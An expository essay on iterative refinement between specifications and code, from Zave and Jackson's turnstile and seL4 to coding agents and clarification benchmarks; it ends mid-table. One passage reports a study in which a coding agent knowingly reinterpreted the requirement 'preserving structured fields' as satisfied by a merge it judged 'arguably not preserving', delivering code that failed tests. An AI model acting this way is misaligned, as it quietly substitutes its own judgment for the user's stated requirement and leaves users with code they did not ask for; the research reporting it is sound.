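# Iterative refinement between specification and code, and what it implies for AI-generated programs

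## Intent, requirements, specifications and programs

In iterative refinement between specification and code, the people building a piece of software revise both the program and a description of what it must do, using each to correct the other, until the program serves its purpose. The process is much older than AI, but it has changed since AI systems began to write programs from requests in ordinary language, because a person may now say only what they want and see only the result. Explaining what happens in between requires several terms that people often confuse when they talk about software.

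### From what a user wants to what a program does

Intent is what the user wants, including anything they have not put into words. Stated requirements are the conditions the user has expressed. True requirements are the conditions the program must meet to serve its purpose, whether or not anyone has stated them. A specification is a written description, in prose, tests or logic, of what a program must do. A program is a set of instructions a computer carries out.

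*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a small example of how a program can differ from what its user meant. A user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the function might return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, dropping every repeated number. Both results fit the request. A language model will typically write the version that keeps one copy, so a user who meant the other gets a program that runs and looks right but is wrong. Lahiri calls this difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap".

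One way to narrow it is a postcondition, a statement that must hold of a function's result whenever the function finishes. For the user who wanted 1, 3, 4, Lahiri writes a postcondition in two parts: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. A computer can evaluate both parts, so this is a formal specification, one written in a language exact enough for a machine to check a program against it. A sound specification accepts all correct behaviour, and a complete one rejects all incorrect behaviour. This one is sound but not complete, because the output 1, 1, 3, 4 satisfies both parts even though the input contains only one 1. An oracle is anything that can settle whether a given output is right, such as a test, a reference program, a prover or a person. Lahiri argues that the only oracle for the specification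 itself is the user, who therefore has to notice gaps like this one.

### The machine and the world around it

Removing duplicates happens entirely inside a computer, but most programs matter for their effects outside one, in the environment. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out the environment's role in the 1990s, most fully in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). Zave summarizes the paper's lesson as being that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing". The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary drawn from the paper, defines the environment as the part of the real world that bears on the project, and the machine as the computer-based device that the developers will build and connect to it. A requirement is a wish about how the customer would like the environment to be because of the machine. A domain assumption is a factual claim about how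 the environment is without the machine or in spite of it. A specification is also a wish, but one that a programmer can implement directly.

Zave and Jackson's relation ties the three together:

domain assumptions, specification ⊢ requirements

The symbol ⊢ means that the right side follows logically from the left. If the world matches the assumptions and the machine behaves as specified, the customer gets what they asked for. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, adds that the statements on the left must be consistent with each other. This matters because anything follows from a contradiction.

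Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, illustrate the relation with a turnstile at a zoo entrance. A visitor inserts a coin and pushes the barrier to an intermediate position, after which the barrier keeps rotating on its own and nudges the visitor inside. A small computer can send the turnstile a locking or unlocking signal. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, and it wants anybody who has paid to be able to enter. It does not want coins and entries to have to alternate, because that would inconvenience a teacher paying for a whole class. The no-free-entry requirement is therefore that the number of entries never exceeds the number of coins.

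No programmer can implement that sentence as it stands. The computer registers coins and pushes but has no way to detect an entry, and it cannot make anyone insert a coin. A specification, by Jackson and Zave's rules, may mention only events that the machine shares with the environment, may constrain only events that the machine controls, and may set conditions only on what has already happened. To get from the requirement to something that obeys these rules, the engineer needs facts about the turnstile:

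- Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push.
- As long as unlocking and locking signals alternate, starting with an unlock, a push is possible only after an unlock and before the next lock.
- Hydraulic damping puts at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 milliseconds between that entry and the next push.

Every entry follows a push, so the machine can keep entries from exceeding coins by using the lock to keep pushes from exceeding coins. After the push that uses up the last coin, damping prevents another push for 760 milliseconds, so the specification requires the machine to lock within that period. Other clauses forbid locking while a coin is in credit and require unlocking within 250 milliseconds of payment. If the machine waits for most of the 760 milliseconds before locking, the next visitor has time to insert a coin, which makes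 the lock unnecessary and lets the queue move smoothly.

Suppose the damper wears out and the barrier swings round in 500 milliseconds. The program waits 700 milliseconds before it locks, as the specification permits, and a second visitor pushes at 510 milliseconds and enters without paying. The program has met its specification, but the zoo's requirement has failed. In Jackson and Zave's definitions, the duty to lock also applies only while pushes and coins are equal. Once pushes have overtaken coins, no clause requires a lock, and the gate may stay open until visitors insert enough coins to make the counts equal again. Testing the program against the specification would not reveal these problems, because the fault is in the assumption about how the hydraulic damper behaves.

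The same pattern has contributed to deaths. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) uses Jackson's example of aircraft reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing and must be available only while the plane is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense "moving on the runway", so the specification enables reverse thrust if and only if sensors detect that the wheels are turning. This works if the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer did not detect the landing, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the plane ran off the end of the runway, killing two people. The accident had several causes, but this was a major one.

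An assumption can also fail because of something that seems unrelated to the problem. Van Lamsweerde describes a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the speed rises because the driver has pressed the accelerator and wants to leave. But switching on the air conditioning also raises the engine speed.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that the program meets its specification, while validation means checking that the specification and the program serve the user's real needs. The turnstile with the worn damper passes verification but fails validation. In 1984 the engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, "am I building the product right?" (verification) and "am I building the right product?" (validation), which are reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*.

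Easterbrook breaks the two down further into four questions, some of which a machine could answer. Whether the program satisfies its specification is objective if the specification is precise enough, and tests and proofs increasingly settle it automatically. Whether the specification and the domain assumptions together yield the stated requirements is also objective in principle, although few people write requirements and assumptions precisely enough for a machine to check. The other two questions are whether anyone has found all the relevant requirements and whether the assumptions are true. Easterbrook holds that these are subjective by nature, since two people can disagree about what is true of the world or what the real need is.

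Sources differ on what to call the logical step from specification to stated requirements. Easterbrook counts it as verification, while course slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call it the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". Using "verification" only for checking a program against its specification avoids the confusion. Proving the formula does not show that its premises are true. Börger, in *Why Programming Must Be Supported by Modeling and How?*, explains that no proof could, because it would have to compare a model with the real world, and the real-world side mostly exists only in the heads of people who know the field and cannot be analyzed mathematically. Experts can only inspect the model and run experiments that might refute it.

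### Two meanings of refinement

"Refinement" names two rather different activities. In the formal tradition, an engineer takes a specification as fixed and transforms it into code by steps that each preserve correctness, so the finished program comes with a proof that it meets the specification. Wing and Zaremski (1991), in *Unintrusive Ways to Integrate Formal Specifications in Practice*, remark that the only creativity left here is in choosing what to transform next and which of many provably correct transformations to apply. Jackson and Zave regard their step from requirement to specification as loosely analogous, because the requirements engineer removes whatever the machine cannot sense or control, much as a programmer removes whatever the computer cannot execute.

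In iterative refinement, the engineer writes a specification and some code, finds that they disagree with each other or with the world, and changes whichever is at fault. Wing and Zaremski depict formal specification, implementation, checking and informal documentation as proceeding in parallel, though not in lockstep. A result in any of them can alter the next round of the others. They object to tidier models because those hide the false starts and feedback loops of real projects. Even Börger, whose method relies on correctness-preserving steps, accepts that requirements, specification and domain assumptions may not become final until the code exists. One reason they keep changing, according to Easterbrook, is that users who see a prototype think of new things they want.

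Formal refinement cannot replace iterative refinement. A turnstile controller derived correctly from its specification would still lock at 700 milliseconds.

### The loop and where errors enter

Laid out in order, the iterative process has seven steps, and each lets in errors of its own. The zoo can serve again.

1. Elicit: find out what the user means. The error here is a requirement that nobody mentions or that the developer misunderstands, as when a developer who has not heard about school parties insists on one coin, one entry.
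2. Write down: turn requirements and domain assumptions into a specification. Ambiguous wording, missing conditions and false assumptions enter here, the figure for the damping among them.
3. Build: produce the program. Ordinary coding errors belong here, such as a miscounted coin, and so do a builder's private reinterpretations of the text.
4. Check: compare the program with the specification, and the specification with what the user needs. Tests cover only some inputs, and a test can itself be wrong.
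5. Decide what was wrong. A failed check may yield a counterexample, a concrete input on which the program breaks its specification. That establishes a disagreement without settling which side is at fault, and the engineer may "repair" correct code to suit a mistaken test.
6. Learn from use. Visitors arrive with prams, and the zoo discovers a requirement it had never thought to state. The error is to miss the signal, or to blame the visitors.
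7. Change. The zoo raises its price or buys a turnstile with a different damper, and the developers update the code but leave an old assumption in place, or break something that used to work.

Nobody goes through these steps just once in sequence, and a mistake made while eliciting requirements may surface only when the software is in use. *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It*, from the University of Waterloo, gives older figures for where software defects originate: 50 to 60 per cent in the requirements phase, 15 to 30 per cent in design and 10 to 20 per cent in implementation. Börger quotes an accident analysis that traces nearly all the serious accidents involving software over a twenty-year period to flawed requirements. These numbers describe human teams, so they are a weak guide to how errors divide when an AI builds the software. But they do suggest that making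 code cheaper to produce would leave most of these errors in place.

### When an AI does the building

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files, runs programs and acts on the results over many steps. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) describes its core as a cycle of receiving a task, calling tools, observing the results and producing output. Many users of these agents are not engineers; according to *AgentSWE* (2026), they describe what they need and delegate the rest. The loosest way of working is vibe coding, a term coined by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which the user accepts generated code with little or no review and judges it, if at all, by how it behaves. In spec-driven development, the user writes and revises a specification from which the agent produces the code. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) found three grades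 of this practice in use: developers may discard the specification after one task, keep it alongside the code for later changes, or treat it as the only file a human edits. *Introducing Consort* (2026) describes the field using the same three grades.

However the user works, the agent needs premises that the user did not supply. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, apply Zave and Jackson's relation here. An implementation may satisfy a requirement given what the task description states, or only given something the agent has concluded for itself. In one case, the task concerned a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. A method had to repair the fields that had failed to convert "while preserving structured fields". The agent first considered applying new data only to the failed fields, which was correct. It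 then chose to merge everything, which could overwrite good fields, and wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The program failed two of 69 tests.

Wang and Zhang call this specification satisficing. They sort the agent's reasons into four types: the requirement can be read another way, the awkward scenario will not arise, a weaker version is good enough, or the requirement conflicts with another one. The agent had the right answer and then went wrong about the text in front of it, whereas an engineer who trusts the damper is wrong about the world. The mistake is hard to spot afterwards because, as *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) points out, finished code does not show which assumptions came from the developer and which from the agent.

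How much this matters depends on how long the agent works alone. In an experiment by Monperrus, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built a new coding agent from a 926-word specification and a one-line instruction. The new agent then built another from the same specification, and both passed a manual check against it without anyone editing the code. Monperrus concludes that engineers should review the specification rather than the program, because an error in the specification will reach every version generated from it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of twenty successive requests taken from the histories of real projects, which is closer to ordinary maintenance. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains, and fewer than two in five without missing a request or breaking an earlier test along the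 way. They failed because they did not notice their own mistakes and built on them, and when asked to review code they could barely tell correct code from incorrect code. Lack of skill did not explain the failures, since agent-written code that had passed verification was nearly as good a base for further work as human code.

Building, one of the seven steps, can already run unattended for long stretches. The question is which of the other six can also run without a person.

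## How human engineers correct specifications and code together

Engineers have argued for decades about how much of a specification to settle before writing code. In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982), William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued that a specification cannot be completed before implementation begins, for two reasons. Limits in the available technology may force changes to the specification, and the programmer's choices during implementation may suggest useful additions to it.

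Code can impose limits that the specification lacks. For example, a specification may let a stack, a store from which a program always removes the most recently added item, grow forever. If a programmer builds the stack as an array, a block of memory of fixed size, it has a maximum depth, and anyone who relies on the specification needs to know that maximum. Code can also suggest additions to the specification. Swartout and Balzer imagine a text editor whose search command reuses an existing pattern-matching routine. The routine happens to accept wild cards, symbols that stand for any text, so the engineers may as well offer them to users and add them to the specification.

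### The package router

Their longer example is the controller of a package router, a machine that sorts packages as they slide downhill. An entry station reads each package's destination code and releases the package into a network of pipes. At each fork, a switch sends the package down one of two pipes, and every route ends in a bin. The obvious specification is that each package reaches the bin that matches its code.

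The switches make this impossible to guarantee. A switch has sensors where packages enter and leave it, and the controller may flip it only when no package lies between them. Packages slide at different, unpredictable speeds, so one can catch up with the package ahead. Suppose the first package has to go left and the second has to go right, but the second reaches the switch while the first is still inside. The controller cannot flip the switch in time, so both packages go left. A better program would not help, because the controller cannot slow a package that is already in the pipes.

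The entry station can briefly hold back each package, so that packages less often reach a switch that needs flipping while the package ahead is still there. This also means that the machine sorts fewer packages an hour, and no reasonable delay prevents every such case. The engineers therefore have to weaken the specification to require that a package reach its bin unless this happens. The new specification must also cover misrouted packages. It usually allows them to end up in any bin, since a package may miss its turn at several switches in a row, and it requires the controller to report them.

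An implementation can also suggest additions to the specification, such as reporting which bin a stray package reached. The engineers installed the sensors so that the controller could set the switches safely, but the same sensors let it follow a package down the pipes, so reporting the bin takes very little extra work. Nobody would have asked for this at the start, when the specification allowed no stray packages.

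In Jackson and Zave's turnstile, engineers found facts about the world that let the machine meet the zoo's requirement unchanged. There are no such facts for the router, so the requirement has to be relaxed. An engineer can work out how many strays a given delay will produce, but has to ask whoever runs the depot to decide whether faster sorting is worth forty strays a day.

Balzer's research group designed a specification language, Gist, without regard to how a computer might execute it. The group wanted engineers to turn Gist specifications into programs through transformations that preserve correctness, with a computer doing much of the work. Feather (1984), in *Specification and Transformation*, explained why this work would be "automated, not automatic". The group's stock of techniques had gaps, the best way to implement two parts together was not always the best way to implement each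 alone, and an attempt at implementation could lead to discoveries that called for a different specification. The group also found that people had trouble reading Gist. Swartout wrote a tool that paraphrased specifications in English, and even experienced users found it helpful for locating errors, apparently because the paraphrase drew attention to things they had overlooked in the formal notation.

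### The case for specifying first

Others saw more danger in starting to program too soon. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, called the transition from analysing requirements to specifying a program "the most crucial stage in the whole project". Hoare argued that finding a single error or simplification there would justify all the effort spent on it, and that the great majority of projects that were cancelled or failed at delivery had begun to fail at this stage.

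Hoare knew the standard complaint that customers do not know what they want and change their minds once they do. The answer was stricter management. Managers should work to capture the true requirements, have the most experienced architects review every part of the specification, and set procedures and deadlines for changing it. Most importantly, they should stop programmers from starting early, because code written before anyone knows its purpose hampers all later work.

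Hoare wanted engineers to design tests at the start of a project, partly because working out what to test exposes ambiguities in the specification while it is still easy to change. When a test fails, he wanted them to look beyond the faulty line, as a factory examines its production line after finding a defective part, because fixing only the fault leaves its cause in place. He conceded that fixing faults one at a time works surprisingly well for software, perhaps because the bugs most likely to cause trouble do so early. Hoare was surveying good engineering practice, and he gave no figures for how much a better specification would save.

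People who favour finishing the specification first often cite Winston Royce's 1970 paper *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* as the source of the waterfall model, in which a team completes requirements, design, coding and testing one after another. Royce drew that sequence but wrote that carrying it out in this simple form "is risky and invites failure", because nobody observes how the program uses time and storage until testing, near the end. If it uses too much, the team has to change the requirements or redesign a large part of the program, and Royce expected the schedule or budget to overrun by up to 100 per cent.

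Royce's remedies included formally involving the customer at several points before delivery, and building a new kind of program twice. In a thirty-month project, the team might spend ten months on a pilot version to find out where the design gives trouble, then build the version that the customer receives. Royce also wanted far more design documentation than most teams write, but he still argued for using code to correct the plan. Swartout and Balzer later made a similar point.

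Berry and Wing (1984), in *Specifying and Prototyping*, suggested why both camps had successes. They had consulted for a company that formally specified secure systems before building them, and had also written software by making a prototype first. They observed that with both methods, the delivered program is a second pass through the problem. The engineers have already written the system out once, either in logic, which they put through a theorem prover, or in a programming language, which they put through a compiler, test data and the users. Berry and Wing suspected that going through the problem twice matters more than which language the engineers use the first time.

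Their one condition was that a machine must check the first pass. They remarked that anyone who has written a specification without such help knows how easy it is to gloss over a major design flaw, and that a tool prevents this. They therefore expected less from formal specifications that no tool had processed and from hasty prototypes. Their examples of success ranged from secure systems with proved specifications to the Unix operating system, which had earlier versions before the one in use.

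Berry and Wing were right to call their conclusions conjectures. They set out to explain only successful projects, so we can't tell from their list how often two passes end in failure, though they accepted that some do. They also allowed that the benefit might be mostly psychological, coming from what the engineers learn. If so, much of what the first pass produces is knowledge in the engineers' heads, which a newcomer given only the finished document would lack.

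### Errors in two spacecraft

These arguments rest on experience and examples. Robyn Lutz instead counted errors in a 1993 study of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, which *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) summarizes. Lutz examined errors found during integration and system testing, when engineers put the parts together and test the whole. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo could have had significant or catastrophic effects. To learn why these errors went undetected for so long, Lutz traced each one back to the fault in the program, the human mistake that caused it, and the weakness in the team's way of working that made the mistake likely.

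In about half the faults, 52 per cent on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo, the software performed a required operation incorrectly. In others, an operation was missing, often a check that incoming data were reasonable. Some faults were conditions with a wrong value or limit, and 73 per cent of these were dangerous. Faults of all these kinds usually occurred because somebody had not recognized or not understood a requirement. In nearly half of the dangerous faults with that cause, the requirement was missing.

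Faults in the way the software interacted with other components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers. For instance, when nobody had documented how a piece of hardware behaved, or nobody had passed the document on, the programmers made wrong assumptions about the spacecraft.

Lutz's sample probably exaggerates the share of requirements errors in software generally, because it starts at integration testing and leaves out mistakes that programmers had already caught themselves. Within the sample, dangerous errors tended to originate in inadequate requirements, while harmless ones originated more often in design. The late start does not explain this difference, since both kinds of error came from the same stage of testing. Dangerous functional faults were also more than twice as likely as harmless ones to stem from imprecise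 or unsystematic specifications.

Correcting such an error takes knowledge that the program and its specification do not contain. As with the turnstile's damper, only someone who knows the equipment can see that a number is wrong. Lutz therefore recommended using formal specifications alongside prose ones, and more informal talk between teams responsible for different parts of the system. When requirements change, the people writing the tests also need to be told, since a change that seems to concern one component often affects another later.

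The corrections continued after launch. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) objected to the phrase "requirements elicitation" because it suggests that a good process could find every requirement early. They also studied seven spacecraft already in flight, where unexpected events led engineers to change the requirements for the onboard software (*Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*).

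### What a proof changed in the seL4 kernel

Lutz's engineers worked largely from prose, but Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), a team in Australia, went through the loop with specifications written in logic and the strictest check available, mathematical proof. In *seL4*, they proved that an operating-system kernel, the part of the system with unlimited access to the hardware, always behaves as its specification requires. The kernel consists of 8,700 lines of C code and 600 of assembly code. The proof covers the C code and assumes that the compiler, assembly code and hardware work correctly.

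The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification stated what each operation does. An executable specification added the data structures and algorithms, and a tool generated it from a prototype in the language Haskell. The designers could run real programs on this prototype, using simulated hardware, before anyone had proved anything. The third level was C code, which engineers wrote by hand from the prototype for speed. The proof had two steps, showing that the executable specification agrees with the abstract one and that the C code agrees with the executable one. When a step could not be proved, someone had to change one of the descriptions.

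| Step of the proof | Changes to the specifications | Changes to the C code |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract to executable specification | About 300 to the abstract and 200 to the executable one; about half concerned bugs and the rest made the proof more convenient | None reported |
| Executable specification to C | 44 to make the proof easier, 34 to record limits of the implementation | 144 defects corrected, 54 changes to help the proof |

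The bugs in the specifications were deeper than those in the C code. Some operations did not check user input. Others had side effects that, partway through the operation, broke a condition the rest of the kernel relied on, or they assumed something that was not always true. None of the defects that the proof found in the C code involved a flawed algorithm. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or code that a programmer had forgotten to update after the specification changed. In one case, the hardware signalled "no interrupt" with 0xFF, which most of the code handled correctly, but one check looked for a null value instead. Many of these simple mistakes could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

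The table shows that even specialists writing a specification in logic did not get it right the first time. It does not show that the specifications were worse than the code, because changes vary in size and about half of those in the first step repaired nothing. The design was also still changing when work on the abstract specification began. The designers recorded their decisions in the Haskell prototype, and the abstract specification had to be updated to match. *Verifying an Operating System Kernel* (2007) gives an interim count that fits this explanation, with 90 patches to the abstract specification and 22 to the Haskell kernel.

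The 34 limits are like the one imposed by Swartout and Balzer's array-based stack. One of them was the maximum size of the identifiers that the kernel gives to areas of memory. Nobody had wanted a maximum, but the C code had one, and Klein and colleagues judged that users should see it in the specification. They could instead have treated each limit as a defect and rewritten the code. The proof could not establish whether a limit was acceptable, so a person had to decide.

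Changes made to help the proof called for a similar judgement. The proof team often wanted to rearrange code, so they consulted the designers, who could predict how a change would affect the kernel's speed. Klein and colleagues considered this collaboration essential to finishing in the time available. A team with no say over the kernel's design would have had to verify the code as written, even where that made the proof harder.

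The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 and the rest for tools and general research. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. These figures are for proofs written by people in the 2000s, but the division of effort is still informative. The proof step between the two specifications took eight person-years, and the step from there to the C code took fewer than three. Most of the hard thinking had gone into what the design relied on, and the C programmers then worked from a description that the team had already corrected.

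Klein and colleagues also addressed a cynic's objection that such a proof shows only that the program has exactly the same bugs as its specification. They agreed that the proof does not guarantee the behaviour users expect, but argued that people are more likely to notice mistakes in the abstract specification than in the C code, because it is a third of the size and uses simpler concepts.

### Where verified systems still went wrong

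Eight years later, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested that defence in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They studied three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps copies of data consistent across several computers and has a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, writing tests, and running the systems while a tool duplicated and reordered network messages and interrupted writes to disk.

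None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols that the computers use to agree with each other, which are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues had spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs, and they found many among the known bugs in mature systems without proofs. So the proofs had worked as intended. Eleven of the 16 bugs were in or beneath the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications.

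The bugs at this boundary came from false beliefs about the computer running the verified code, so they are failed domain assumptions in Zave and Jackson's sense. Verdi's server treated the result of a single network read as a client's whole request, and crashed when only part had arrived. It also erased its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost both. Chapar implemented an algorithm designed for a reliable network, but sent its messages by a method that can drop or duplicate them. If an old update arrived twice, the second copy could overwrite a newer value.

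One bug was in code generated directly from the verified part. When a computer rejoined the group after missing more than 500,000 requests, a Verdi function that listed the missing entries ran out of memory and crashed the server helping it catch up. The proof was correct about what the function computes, but it assumed unlimited memory. The stack and array examples involved similar limits, but this time nobody had written the limit down.

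The tools had fewer errors, but these were more insidious because two of the three could lead IronFleet's checker to accept an incorrect program. In Chapar, an assertion meant to detect inconsistent data could never fail because it repeated the condition under which the program reached it.

Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small basis for percentages, and the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed errors elsewhere. Still, tests aimed mainly at the boundary code, which amounted to a few hundred lines, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no shim bugs. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* similarly argues that programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, are only as solid as their implementers' assumptions, however sound the formal model. Antithesis sells testing services,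 so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Fonseca and colleagues reached it independently.

### What the engineer brings to a correction

Engineers sometimes need knowledge that no document contains. Chapar could send a server a message made from pieces of two other messages. Fonseca and colleagues traced this to a standard library function which, when a message was too large to send, kept the first part and attached it to whatever the program sent next. The library's documentation did not mention this behavior, so they discovered it by experimenting and reading the library's code. They then told the library's developers, who confirmed the problem and began discussing how to fix it. Lutz's programmers also needed undocumented knowledge, in their case from people who knew the spacecraft.

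Users supply a different kind of knowledge because they do things the engineers did not plan for. Before the seL4 team began the second step of its proof in earnest, students were already using the kernel in projects and colleagues were adapting it to another processor. Together they exposed 16 defects. Royce's pilot version and Berry and Wing's prototype also rely on learning from unplanned use, and an engineer without access to users cannot get the same knowledge by reading the specification more carefully.

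Even when all the facts are known, someone needs the authority to change the goal. *Software Requirements*, an early paper on the subject, describes a school of thought that held that requirements are correct by definition and that implementers should not question them. This view lost followers as the industry gained experience. But if requirements can be wrong, someone must have the authority to say so, and the remaining specification bug shows how awkward this can become.

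A client that gets no answer from a server sends its request again, so the server may receive the same request twice but should act on it only once. IronFleet's server did this correctly, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to switch the protection off, and the altered server still passed verification. When they reported this as a bug, the developers replied that they had known of the omission, that the consistency property they had promised did not include this guarantee as they understood it, and that the application running on the server could discard duplicates itself. The developers explained this in a comment in the source code and left the specification unchanged.

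The researchers still called it a bug, because applications generally rely on the guarantee and would produce wrong results without it. Both sides agreed on what the program did and what the specification allowed, but disagreed about what the system should guarantee its users. The developers' view prevailed because it was their system.

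## Finding out what the user means before and during coding

IronFleet's developers and their critics disagreed about what a system should guarantee. Often, though, the user knows what they want but hasn't said it. For example, someone who asks a coding agent to "remove duplicates from a list" usually knows whether 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4, and could choose immediately if shown both results. Finding requirements the user has never thought of takes other methods.

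The agent can ask whether to keep one copy of each repeated number. It can show the user one of the two results and ask whether it is right. Or it can write the more likely version, deliver it and wait for corrections.

Asking the user before writing any code takes little work because the agent has nothing to revise yet. It can also settle questions that no example can, such as who may see the results. But the agent has to notice that something is missing, and its question can be as ambiguous as the request. For example, a user asked "Should I remove all the duplicates?" will say yes whichever way they interpret the question.

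An example avoids that trap. The user only has to look at 1, 3, 4 and say whether it is right, and the agent can keep the answer as a test, which is one of the simplest forms of specification. But an example settles only the case it covers, and it suits small functions better than, say, a change to how a payroll system handles leave.

Users have the least to do at the start when the agent writes a draft first, since they can react to a working program instead of describing one in advance. However, the agent may have to redo some of its work, and any error the user overlooks stays in the program.

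### Choosing an example to show

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder that chooses the examples automatically. It exploits the fact that a language model, given the same request many times, writes programs that behave differently. An input on which they disagree is a likely point of ambiguity. TiCoder works as follows:

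1. The user describes a function in ordinary language and gives its name and inputs.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs. It also writes tests, each pairing an input with an expected output. Some of these tests are wrong, but the user's rejection of a wrong test is informative too.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and records which candidates pass.
4. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly.
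5. The user accepts the test, rejects it, or replies that the function need not handle that input.
6. If the user accepts the test, TiCoder discards the candidates that fail it. If the user rejects the test, TiCoder discards the candidates that pass it. The third reply discards nothing.
7. TiCoder repeats steps 4 to 6 until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests. It then hands over the remaining candidates, along with the tests that the user approved.

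Lahiri describes a request, similar to the duplicates problem, to find the elements that two lists share. In one proposed test, the correct output for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] is [2, 2]. By rejecting this test, a user indicates that each shared element should appear only once, without having to think of the question themselves.

A short calculation shows why TiCoder prefers an even division. Suppose eight candidates remain, all behaving differently and each equally likely to be the one the user wants. Identifying it takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, where one bit is what a yes-or-no answer supplies when both answers are equally likely. If a fraction *p* of the candidates pass a test, the user's answer supplies on average

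−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

If four of eight equally likely candidate programs pass a test and four fail, the user's answer provides exactly 1 bit of information. If seven pass and one fails, the answer provides about 0.54 bits on average. It may identify the odd candidate as the right program and end the search, but seven times in eight it eliminates only that candidate. Three tests that each split the remaining candidates evenly always identify the right program, whereas tests that each isolate one candidate take 4.4 answers on average and sometimes seven.

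TiCoder itself uses a simpler score, the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. An even division scores 1 and a seven-to-one division scores 1/7, so the order is the same. However, candidates that crash on a test count in neither group, so a test can score highly even when most candidates crash on it. For a function that computes the ratio of zeros to non-zeros in a list, the highest-scoring test used an empty list. Of 80 candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The reference program also crashes on an empty list, so the correct reply was that the function need not handle one, which gave TiCoder no useful information.

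The calculation also holds only if the program the user wants is among the eight. Language models usually keep one copy of each number, so all eight candidates may share that reading of "remove duplicates". They then agree on every input where the two readings differ, and no test that divides them can reveal the mistake. The user might still discover it if TiCoder showed the result 1, 2, 3, 4 for some other reason and the user rejected it, leaving no candidates. Drawing more candidates from the same model helps only if some of them adopt the other reading.

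### Whether people judge code better with examples

Fifteen programmers took part in a controlled study of TiCoder. Nine came from universities, although Lahiri calls the group professional developers. Each programmer did three short tasks, which involved reading a description of a function and up to five programs, then picking the correct program or saying that there was none. Four of the original five programs had bugs, which GPT-3.5 had produced without being asked to.

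Participants who saw only the five programs judged correctly 40 per cent of the time. Those who first accepted or rejected two tests reached 84 per cent. In another version, participants had to type the expected output themselves and scored 64 per cent, which was not a statistically significant improvement on 40. Participants reported less mental effort with both versions, but neither significantly changed how long they took.

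The study's design contributed to the large rise from 40 to 84 per cent. Fakhoury and colleagues had chosen tests that would eliminate one or two of the faulty programs, so a participant who answered correctly had three or four programs to choose from instead of five. Participants also had a clear description and could ask about it. The study therefore shows how well people recognize correct code in functions of a few lines when they already know what they want.

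It also shows why typing the output is harder than judging it. One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that answer in a proposed test accepted it. Half of the participants who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. After a mistake like this, TiCoder discards every correct program.

To try more problems than 15 people could, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with a reference program that always answers correctly. On 427 short Python problems, GPT-4-32k's first program was right 67 per cent of the time. One accept-or-reject answer raised this to 82 per cent, and four more raised it only to 84. When the model was asked no questions but had all of the benchmark's own tests in its instructions, it reached 81 per cent. One well-chosen example thus helped about as much as several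 that nobody had selected for the purpose, though a real user would sometimes answer wrongly.

### Whether agents ask

In a large program, the missing information is often a value or rule that the user could supply in a sentence. Asking is the natural way to get it, but agents seldom do.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) added three to five gaps to each of the 300 tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Half the tasks were changes to real software and half were database queries. The gaps were missing facts, ambiguous phrases or contradictions. For example, one query concerned "quick pit stops" but gave no time limit. Agents could question a simulated person, who supplied the information if the question was aimed at a gap and otherwise replied only that the question was irrelevant. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

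| Model | Software, complete information | Software, agent must ask | Database, complete information | Database, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67 | 2 | 86 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 1 | 86 | 17 |
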